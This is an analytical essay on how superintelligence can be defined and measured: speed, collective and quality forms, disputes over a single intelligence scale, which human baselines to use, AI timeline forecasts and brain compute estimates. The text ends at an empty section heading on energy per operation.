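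EA Forum, following Bostrom, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of "any current cognitive system". It can do more work at once than a brain, though none of its members has to be cleverer than a person. Current cognitive systems presumably include companies and research fields, so the benchmark is much higher than one brain, and no existing institution can exceed it.

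The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is nearly circular. *Superintelligence 5* explains it better, as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be better or faster at the things people already do. Taken literally, this means it could lose to humans on every task in a test made up of human tasks. On the tasks where it was superior, humans would score zero, so the comparison would show that it was ahead but give little idea of how far.

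These forms overlap. According to the guide, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. A fast mind doesn't have to split up a task or spend time communicating, so it can probably do anything a comparable collective can. Groups benefit from members who know different things, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

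Quality is harder to reduce to speed. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, but at one operation a second, a program that needs 10¹⁵ operations would take about 32 million years. The machine is therefore merely faster than the person if there is no time limit, but within any realistic limit it can do something the person can't.

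Bostrom also distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A fast mind could eventually design a better one, for example, so he thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach. This is reasonable when asking what superintelligence might lead to, but it doesn't help compare a machine with a brain, because people would have the same indirect reach if they managed to build a superintelligence.

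### A thinker a thousand times faster

Suppose an engineer makes an exact software copy of someone's brain and runs it 1,000 times faster. The copy has no new abilities, so it should do as well as the person on an exam with no time limit. But in a three-hour exam, it has the equivalent of 125 days to think and will probably get a much higher mark. Speed therefore counts as a separate respect in which the copy beats the brain in the untimed exam, while in the timed exam it improves the copy's answers.

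Bostrom uses larger factors in a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). He says a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at the lower speed equals about four and a half years, and eight hours at the higher speed equals about 900 years. He also says the slower mind could watch a falling teacup for several hours. That is a slight exaggeration, because a cup falls a metre in under half a second, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter.

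Aaronson claims that his sped-up Einstein would need only hours to get from the physics of 1904 to special relativity, and a few more days to reach general relativity. Einstein published the special theory in 1905 and completed the general theory in 1915. At 1,000 times the speed, a year of Einstein's work would take about nine hours and ten years would take less than four days, so the claim is correct if the copy repeats what Einstein did and never has to wait for anyone else.

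It is unclear how much more a scientist would discover by thinking faster. In a comment on the debate, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagines speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. He expects thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. He accepts that a fast Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but doubts that anyone can say how much more would have followed. Aaronson had already called it a "radical, non-obvious position" to claim that Einstein would achieve little more with a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge.

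Einstein's later life gives Davis some support. He lived for almost 40 years after completing general relativity, and spent much of that time on a unified theory that never worked. The copy would live through those 40 years in about a fortnight. However, Aaronson's Einstein never ages and can read about everything physicists have discovered since. We can't conclude much from either argument about the copy's other 960 years.

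Davis's example shows that speed only multiplies what the original mind would have done. Bostrom's speed superintelligence can be a sped-up copy of a typical mind, but if the benchmark is the best human brains, that copy would have to do better physics than Einstein. A thousand years of study might be enough for that, though no one has been able to test it.

How much a fast thinker gains also depends on the task. If a project needs six months of thought and six months of laboratory work, thinking a thousand times faster reduces the total from twelve months to six months and about four hours. Theoretical work can benefit more. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argues that the ideas underlying special relativity were in place by 1862, so a sufficiently quick mind could have discovered the theory 43 years earlier.

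### An expert at everything

A sped-up copy is a fairly easy case, because it is never worse than the original. It is harder to classify a machine that is better than each person at some things and worse at others. Suppose that three specialists and an AI take tests in three subjects, each marked out of 100:

| | Mathematics | Law | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53 |
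| Lawyer | 35 | 92 | 45 | 57 |
| Chemist | 40 | 30 | 88 | 53 |
| AI | 88 | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| Best-human record | 90 | 92 | 88 | 90 |

The AI's average is about 31 points higher than the best individual's. It beats each specialist in two of the three subjects. Yet it breaks no human record, because in every subject one of the specialists scores two points higher.

This AI fails Good's definition in all three subjects, because in each one there is somebody it doesn't surpass. It easily meets Bostrom's 2014 definition if "humans" means ordinary people, who would presumably do worse than the specialists. On the easier reading of his 1998 definition, the machine competes against the same few people in every field. The AI beats each specialist in two subjects out of three, which is not "practically every field". But if there were 100 subjects and 100 specialists, each narrowly ahead of the AI in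 one subject and far behind in the rest, the AI would beat each specialist in 99 subjects. That sounds like "practically every field", which is odd because the AI still wouldn't be the best in any subject.

This AI would arguably belong to the intermediate form of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues place between AGI and ASI. It would not be an ASI, because an ASI has to exceed what a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. A group that could send each question to the right specialist would match the best human in every subject, and so beat the AI in all of them.

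The best reason to count an AI that breaks no records as superintelligent in some sense is probably that some problems require several kinds of expertise at once. Suppose a problem has three stages, one in each subject, and each score is the percentage chance of getting that stage right, independent of the other stages. The lawyer then solves the whole problem 14 per cent of the time, each of the other two specialists 11 per cent, and the AI 68 per cent. A team of all three specialists solves it 73 per cent of the time if they hand over their work perfectly, but if each of the two handovers goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, the team's rate drops to 66 per cent, below the AI's.

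So an AI could lose to the best mathematician at mathematics, the best lawyer at law and the best chemist at chemistry, and still beat the three working together. If solving mixed problems counts as a respect, the AI surpasses the best human performance in that respect. This seems a good reason to count the AI as at least a weak form of superintelligence, although its lead in this example is small and disappears if handovers between the experts fail less than about 3 per cent of the time.

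### Objections to a single scale

The average column in the table assumes that different abilities can meaningfully be combined into one number. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, denied this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but some of its other abilities are weak compared with ours.

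Kelly expects that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with the industrial revolution, after which machines as a class could outrun and outlift people, though no one machine could beat an average person at everything. He thinks that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a mind designed to do everything will therefore do each thing worse than a specialised one.

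Some comparisons still make sense when things have many dimensions. A suitcase that is longer, wider and deeper than another is bigger. We need a rule such as volume only when one suitcase is longer and the other is deeper. Kelly is right that intelligence has no accepted equivalent of volume, but "smarter than humans" would be a clear description of a machine that was better than people in every dimension he could name.

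Kelly's argument about trade-offs shows at most that a general machine will lose to specialised *machines*. A phone takes worse photographs than a professional camera, but it outperforms the camera, road atlas and diary a family might have owned in 1985. To show that no machine could beat people at everything, Kelly would have to show that nothing could improve on one of the brain's abilities without sacrificing another. He has no evidence that humans are at the maximum, though it is fair to ask why they couldn't be.

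*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a more careful case against the single scale. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and calls it more general when the goals and environments are more varied. It calls human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to us, sometimes within a single domain. The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems" that far exceed people at some things but have deficits that normal adults lack.

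Image classifiers correctly identify objects in a huge range of pictures, but they also make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people don't notice and make a classifier get it badly wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. An odd mistake may therefore result from a different way of processing pictures. It says little about a system's general ability, though critics often conclude from it that the classifier never understood anything. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

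Their argument against a single scale is that every step of building one involves choices that could reasonably be made differently. Someone would have to divide cognition into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. "Model X" might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This would matter less if all abilities were strongly correlated, because any sensible weighting would then give much the same ranking. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, which may be why IQ tests are informative about people, but there is no reason to expect the same correlations in a machine.

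If this is right, a definition that requires a system to exceed humans in "virtually all domains" has no definite meaning until someone lists the domains, and no list is uniquely correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They also predict that AI's abilities will remain uneven, so people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines have different architectures.

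The prediction is weaker than the argument about domains. A different architecture makes it likely that a machine's abilities will be uneven, but they could still all be above ours. A chess program handles some positions worse than others and still beats the world champion. Particular weaknesses can also disappear. One of Schneider's examples is that chatbots struggle to count, and the chatbots she had in mind included Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

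### How much the choice of weights matters

Abilities can always be combined into a single overall ranking by assigning them weights, but different weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose a machine scores 95 for mathematics, 90 for factual recall and 30 for learning a new job, and a person scores 60, 55 and 85. With equal weights, the machine wins by 72 to 67. If learning a new job counts for half of the total and the other abilities for a quarter each, the person wins by 71 to 61. Employers and mathematicians might reasonably choose different weights.

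The choice of weights is not always so important. In this example, if the other weights are equal, the ranking changes once learning a new job gets more than 39 per cent of the weight, which is a sensible weighting. The AI that took the three specialists' tests has a higher weighted average than every one of them unless a single subject gets more than 95 per cent of the weight, and hardly anyone would defend that as a measure of *general* ability. Compared with the best-human record, the same AI loses whatever the weights are.

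Reporting the range of weights for which a machine comes out ahead would therefore be more informative than publishing a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept this kind of comparison, since they write that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If agreement across almost all plausible metrics is enough to call a chess machine narrower than a person, it should also be enough to call some future machine more intelligent than a person.

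### A formula for superhuman coverage

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* tries to turn "better than humans at virtually everything" into a formula. Its highest level, AAI-5, stands for superintelligence. The scale sorts tasks into families, each with at least five tasks, and scores every task from 0 to 1. The machine's margin over a team of human experts in each family is

*m* = (*q*_A − *q*_H) / (*s* / √*n*)

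where *q*_A and *q*_H are the average scores of the machine and the experts, *n* is the number of tasks in the family, and *s* is the standard deviation of the machine's lead from one task to the next. Coverage is the proportion of families in which *m* reaches the threshold for "superhuman", with 2 as the suggested value.

To reach AAI-5, a system needs coverage of at least 0.95 and a margin above the threshold in *every* family. The second requirement automatically makes the coverage 1. The paper acknowledges this but keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder". In its proof that a less advanced system can eventually reach AAI-5, the margin reaches the threshold in every family, but the stated conclusion covers only 95 per cent of families. The difference matters because if the experts already get full marks in one family, no machine can have a lead there. A rule that demands a lead in every family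 would then make superintelligence impossible, no matter how good the machine was at everything else.

Requiring every family also makes the result depend heavily on luck, because a measured margin varies by about 1 around its true value. A machine whose true margin is 3 will pass in any one family about 84 per cent of the time. With 40 independent families, it will pass in all of them only about once in a thousand attempts.

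A 95 per cent rule would avoid the problem of perfect experts, but the result would depend on how the tasks were grouped. Suppose a machine is superhuman in 19 of 20 families of tasks and fails only in everyday vision. Its coverage is 0.95, so it passes. If someone splits everyday vision into indoor and outdoor scenes and the machine fails in both, its coverage drops to 19 out of 21, or about 0.90, and it no longer counts as superintelligent. The calculator's five kinds of arithmetic raise the same difficulty, which a formula can't remove.

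A more basic flaw is that the margin measures how certain we can be that the machine is ahead, and only indirectly how far ahead it is. The margin grows with the number of tasks, *n*. Suppose a machine leads the experts by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, its margin is 0.5 and it fails. With 400 similar tasks, its margin is 2 and it counts as superhuman, although its lead is still one hundredth of the scale. A machine that leads by 0.30 in a family of only five tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has a margin of about 1.7 and fails.

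Good and Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be far ahead of people, so a tiny lead would not qualify even if it were statistically significant. Subtracting a minimum lead, such as 0.1, from the machine's actual lead before dividing could fix the formula. A longer test would then give more confidence that the lead was large enough, without making a small lead look large. However, a lead of more than 0.1 is impossible where the experts already score above 0.9, so the minimum would have to depend on how much room the test leaves above their scores.

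## Which humans set the bar

The Kardashev-style formula compares a machine with *q*_H, the average score of a team of human experts. Many more machines would count as superhuman if the team were made up of ordinary adults, and far fewer if it were made up of world champions. Companies' definitions of AGI don't specify which humans they mean. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform "humans" at most economically valuable work, and Google defines it as AI that is at least as capable as "humans" at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everybody, or many people at once.

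According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the people are allowed. The paper argues that such choices largely determine whether a system passes.

### From the median adult to a whole organisation

The median adult is the lowest of the usual bars, and the one that Genewein and colleagues use for AGI. It is a sensible standard for everyday tasks, such as following a recipe or summarising a news story. It is hardly a standard for specialised tasks, because the median adult can't read an X-ray or speak Finnish, and even a phrasebook app is better at Finnish. A machine could therefore outperform the median adult at most tasks on a long list and still be unable to replace anyone at work.

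Employers pay people for what they have trained to do, so the trained professional is a better standard for judging whether a machine could do a job. But some professions select people much more strictly than others. The median brain surgeon got through years of competition that the median worker in a job open to anyone did not face. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, corrects for this by defining the "median professional" as the person who would come in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained professionally for the task. This makes professions comparable in theory, but nobody is going to train millions of people in brain surgery to find the median.

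The standard set by the best individual depends on how many people have tried, so it is less definite than it seems. Suppose scores on a puzzle follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. The best of ten people will score about 123 on average, the best of a thousand about 149 and the best of a million about 173. Chess champions come from many millions of players, most of whom started young. The "best human" on a test that researchers devised last year may be the best of a few hundred volunteers who had never seen it before. A machine can therefore become superhuman sooner on a new test than at an old game, even if the two are equally hard.

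The best-human record has the same weakness because it lists only the best individuals. A large organisation can come close to the record, and it can do better than any individual on a project too big for one lifetime. It can also do worse if its members spend too much of their time coordinating.

Tools complicate all of these comparisons. Most adults can multiply two six-digit numbers with a calculator, but few can do it in their heads. If the rules allow every tool, people can copy the machine's own answers. If the rules forbid even pencil and paper, the machine is compared with people working in a way that hardly anyone does.

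### The average person and the panel

On ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to Chollet's puzzle test, people averaged 60 per cent, but each task was solved by at least two of them. The human score can therefore be reported accurately as 60 per cent, for the average test-taker, or 100 per cent, for the group as a whole. An AI that scored 80 per cent would be well above the average test-taker but well below the group.

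A panel can score nearly 100 per cent even if none of its members does. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, independently of everyone else, and a puzzle counts as solved if at least two people solve it. A panel of five would then solve about 91 per cent of the puzzles and a panel of ten 99.8 per cent, though each member could expect to solve only 60 per cent. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so a real panel would improve more slowly as it grew, but its score would still depend on its size. If designers discard every puzzle that fewer than two people can solve, the panel is guaranteed to score 100 per cent. This ensures that the puzzles are solvable, but we can learn little from the panel's score about what any one person can do.

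*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24 per cent on a private set of puzzles, below both human scores. AI systems have since improved quickly on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive environments instead of static puzzles. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. These scores may be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter.

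The question of which tools to allow therefore applies to the machine as well. Astra is clearly short of the human score with one set of software and practically level with another. The human score is also less definite than it looks, because people could solve 100 per cent of the environments between them even if most of the people who tried each one failed.

### Weak human baselines

Researchers often take less care over human baselines than over machine scores. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines for a 2025 position paper, found shortcomings in how researchers had produced them, and called for more rigour and transparency.

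Small samples are a common problem. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five people will be off by more than 9 points about a third of the time. With 400 people, that margin falls to one point.

Even a famous human baseline can come from just one or two people. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that programs must sort into a thousand categories. The "human" error rate of about 5 per cent that developers tried to beat came from one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who first practised on 500 images. A second person, who practised on 100, got about 12 per cent wrong. A program with an error rate of 8 per cent would therefore have beaten the second person but not Karpathy.

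Human scores also depend on effort and incentives. A volunteer who earns a flat fee for an hour of puzzles has little reason not to guess when a puzzle gets tedious, so a low score may reflect boredom as much as ability. A bonus for each correct answer would probably raise the score. Machines don't get bored, and their developers may give them a great deal of computing time. A machine that beats people who had two minutes per question and no reason to care might not beat the same people if they had more time and a reason to try.

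Skill can also vary within a single baseline. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time, so it needs people to do the tasks first. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, says in a comment on the project's model that, as he understands it, the longer tasks tended to go to more skilled people. A task that takes a typical professional twelve hours might then count as an eight-hour task because a highly skilled person finished it in eight. Kokotajlo guesses that this doesn't make a huge difference to METR's results. He would like test designers to publish how long people took and how skilled they were. But collecting the data gets much more expensive as tasks get longer, and at the end of 2025 he worried that METR would basically have given up measuring by 2027.

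Some comparisons leave the human undefined. Fletcher and Khan mention a claim by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top software engineers. Those engineers are at least a real group, although outsiders can't check how good they are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead cites preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste, roughly the ability to choose good research directions and experiments. An expert could be anyone from a recent PhD to the head of a famous laboratory. Which experts are meant matters a lot, because the forecasters estimate that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment they select as the median researcher does.

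### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with a large, well-coordinated group of experts recruited from the whole human population, rather than with an individual. ASI must outperform this group on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which rules out AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain.

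Their example of such a group, tens of thousands of people who spend ten years on one problem, is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and an ASI that was ten times faster would have to outdo all of it in about a year.

The bar is this high partly for convenience. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies of a program running at once, and it is unclear whether to compare it with one person or a large group. Requiring it to outperform the group makes that choice unnecessary.

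The experts may use only the technology of 2010, along with the textbooks, education and other products of culture that existed then. The fixed date keeps the bar from rising as tools improve, but its main purpose is to stop the experts from building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years from a 2010 start would not be enough to build one. They are probably right, though it isn't obvious how far the experts would get. AI researchers went from the technology of 2010 to GPT-3 in ten years, without perfect coordination. If the imaginary experts may invent new tools, their best approach to some problems might be to spend most of the decade building an AI, and an ASI would then have to beat the experts and their AI together. If they must use 2010 computers throughout, the bar is lower.

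The argument doesn't depend on the exact year. Experts in 2010 had the internet and fast computers, but not the AI systems of the past decade.

Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if working with a large group of humans would barely change its performance. Top chess engines are already roughly in this position, because a grandmaster who overruled one would usually make its play worse.

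They reject the alternative partly because it raises the bar, possibly by a lot. If people can use AI to amplify their own abilities, a team of humans and AI might keep outperforming the AI alone long after the AI had met the other definition. They also think the alternative invites the common mistake of assuming that people would be obsolete once they could no longer contribute any thinking to a powerful ASI. People would still be needed to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

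This second objection is mostly to the name. In one way, "human obsolescence" is the better definition, because researchers could test it by comparing a system's performance on a range of tasks with and without human help. They couldn't run a ten-year contest between the system and a whole research field. However, a system could pass the obsolescence test because people were bad at helping it. If its reasoning were too long for anyone to follow, human colleagues might contribute nothing even when they knew something it didn't.

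### Measuring a lead in human gaps

Even after defining which humans to compare against, we still have to decide how large a lead counts as "far above". One solution is to use the distance between two known minds as a unit. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers used the term AI++ for an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The idea is easy to grasp, but we have no test that both people and mice can take to measure that distance.

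The AI Futures Project uses a gap between people instead. It defines ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If *s* is a measure of ability, the condition is

*s*_ASI − *s*_best = 2 × (*s*_best − *s*_median)

An ASI is therefore three times as far above the median as the best human is. For its forecasts, the project asks whether the system could reach this level while fully automating 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, if it appeared today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

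"Twice the gap" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to measure *s*. Suppose the median radiologist misreads 10 per cent of difficult X-rays and the best misreads 4 per cent. The gap is 6 percentage points, so an ASI that beat the best radiologist by twice the gap would have to misread −8 per cent, which is impossible. For research taste, the bar depends on how we measure the gap. If the best researcher gets four times as much from an experiment as the median one, the ASI must get ten times as much as the median researcher if we measure the gap by subtraction, but 64 times as much if we measure it as a ratio.

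The AI Futures Project converts ability into standard deviations. It imagines sampling an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real population, for example from parallel Earths. An AI's ability at a task matches some percentile of this imagined population, and that percentile corresponds to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Because the unit is the same for every task, a lead in law can be compared with a lead in mathematics.

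The required leads are very large, though. In the puzzle example with a million people, the best of them was 73 points above average, so an ASI would have to be 219 points above average, or about 14.6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 10⁴⁸ is that good, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. We can't learn from data on real people what such a person could do, or even whether the bell curve still applies. If only a thousand people had tried the puzzle, the ASI would need to be just 147 points above average, so the bar depends heavily on whom the project counts as the population.

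It is hard to tell whether this definition is stricter than the one from Genewein and colleagues. On a problem that needs a single brilliant idea, a mind far beyond the best human might easily beat a crowd. On a job that can be split up, such as translating a million books, the crowd has an enormous advantage over any one mind, though an AI that could run as a million copies would remove that advantage.

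### How long machines took to cross the human range

If differences between people are a good unit for measuring machines, we might expect machines to take about as long to cross the human range at one task as at another. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, and that Go programs took over 30. It estimates that programs took 3 years to get from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one on ImageNet.

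These periods cover different ranges of human skill. The gap between a chess beginner and the world champion is probably much wider than the gap between an untrained and a trained person at labelling photographs. The human scores for ImageNet also come from very few people. Chess programmers started in the 1950s, with extremely slow computers, whereas ImageNet dates from 2009, so the difference between 49 years and 3 is partly due to the state of computing at the time.

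Even so, the histories are a reason not to treat "the human range" as a fixed distance. A lead of twice the gap between people may be small in absolute terms where practice makes little difference, and huge where it makes a great difference. Leads that are equal in standard deviations needn't be equally hard to achieve.

The AI Futures Project used historical data on how quickly AI moved through the human range on various measures to estimate how quickly it will improve at research taste. If AI crosses that range as slowly as it did in chess, rather than as quickly as it did on ImageNet, the last steps to superintelligence could take much longer. This is one of several reasons the project's simulations vary so much. In some, AI goes from the level of the best human researchers to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

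### The effect on forecasts

In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of particular people, such as nurses or judges, whom they couldn't imagine a machine replacing.

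Another sign that the answers were unstable, according to the AI Futures Project, is that they changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. The project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about the subject. New evidence has tended to change forecasts less than the survey's change of wording did, at least among forecasters who follow the subject closely. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moving from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2029 that August.

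Neither question in the survey specified which human workers the machines had to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more precisely, as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

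The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the experts' median probability for that was 80 per cent. Someone who gave both median answers would see a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so their overall median date would be later.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

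These forecasts concern milestones below the project's own definition of ASI. Before the November update, Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper article, reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50 per cent. In December 2025 his colleague Eli Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that ASI would follow within a year of AI that could fully automate coding, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. The November update brought the earlier milestones forward, so it presumably brings ASI forward too.

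The biggest reason for the update was a METR report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate seems a weak basis for moving a forecast by several years, although Lifland and colleagues also used other evidence, including Anthropic's own data on how much of its research it has automated.

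Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also observes that people use "timelines" for the arrival of very different things. His own usage is an example, since he counts the superhuman AI researcher as a form of superintelligence even though it has to match the best humans in only one profession. A reader told that superintelligence may arrive in 2027 could easily imagine a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything.

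The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier than the panel's mostly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they would still disagree if they measured it against the same humans. The AI Futures Project's human bar is the higher one, matching top experts rather than beating the 90th-percentile professional, so its dates ought to be later. The panel, however, requires success in *every* non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay its date by years, while the AI Futures Project requires success only in virtually all tasks. The panel also answered in the spring of 2026, months before METR's report. But these differences are unlikely to account for two decades.

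## The brain compared with computers as a physical device

Comparing computers with the brain as a physical device avoids having to choose which humans to use as the baseline. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, and its performance can be stated in absolute units such as bits and operations per second. But some of these figures are uncertain by a factor of 10,000, and they are only loosely connected with thinking.

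### Clock speed and thinking speed

Bostrom wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, which is about right. According to Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second. A computer chip runs at about a billion cycles a second, and signals cross its wires at roughly half the speed of light.

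Clock speed overstates how fast a language model thinks, because each step of its computation takes many clock cycles. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) estimates how long a model takes to write. The model's basic step is multiplying two matrices, which takes at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, or more than 6,000 clock cycles. It takes about 100 microseconds if the multiplication is large enough to use the chip efficiently. A typical model needs about 200 of these multiplications, one after another, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token therefore takes 20 milliseconds, so the model writes 50 tokens a second, which Erdil equates to about 20 words. A fast typist manages one or two words a second, so the model writes ten to twenty times faster, despite the million-fold advantage in clock speed.

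The brain performs better than one would expect from its slow neurons because it needs few steps. People can recognise a complicated scene in 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so Cannell concludes that the brain recognises the scene in a dozen to a hundred stages.

Adding more chips doesn't necessarily make one mind faster. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes the result as "Faster clock speed but not faster thought speed". He estimates that a 2021 graphics processor (GPU) could do a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory. Holding one brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which could run 1,000 copies of it at human speed but not one copy 1,000 times faster.

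Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is not a physical limit, because it assumes a general-purpose chip working efficiently. Engineers can gain speed by using chips less efficiently or by designing special ones. *LLMs can be faster*, a note on the website gwern.net, points out that no law of nature makes human thought a speed limit, and that AIs could become much faster than people without becoming much more intelligent. One commenter on Erdil's post proposed building a separate multiplier for every connection in a network, which might run a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an Nvidia H100 chip. The million-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a speed superintelligence would think, at least on hardware anyone is likely to buy.

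### Operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is probably still the most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a computer performs each second on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation.

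Carlsmith used four methods. The mechanistic method, to which he gives most weight, counts the signalling events in the brain and estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce each one. Cannell's inputs are about 2×10¹⁴ synapses (the junctions between neurons), one signal per synapse every two seconds, and one to ten operations per signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith finds a wider range plausible, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

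His "functional" method starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The "limit" method divides the brain's energy supply by the least energy that physics allows for a computation, which gives a ceiling on how much the brain can compute. The last method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain, but he did not check those estimates himself.

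Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 per cent. He adds that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. Cannell thinks the range is much too wide, because the number of synapses and their average firing rate are fairly well known. The estimate also depends on the amount of arithmetic per signal, about which researchers disagree more.

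These are estimates of how much arithmetic would be *sufficient* to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, not measurements of something the brain does. Another design might do the same tasks with far less arithmetic, and Carlsmith's methods can't be used to estimate how much less.

### Energy per operation

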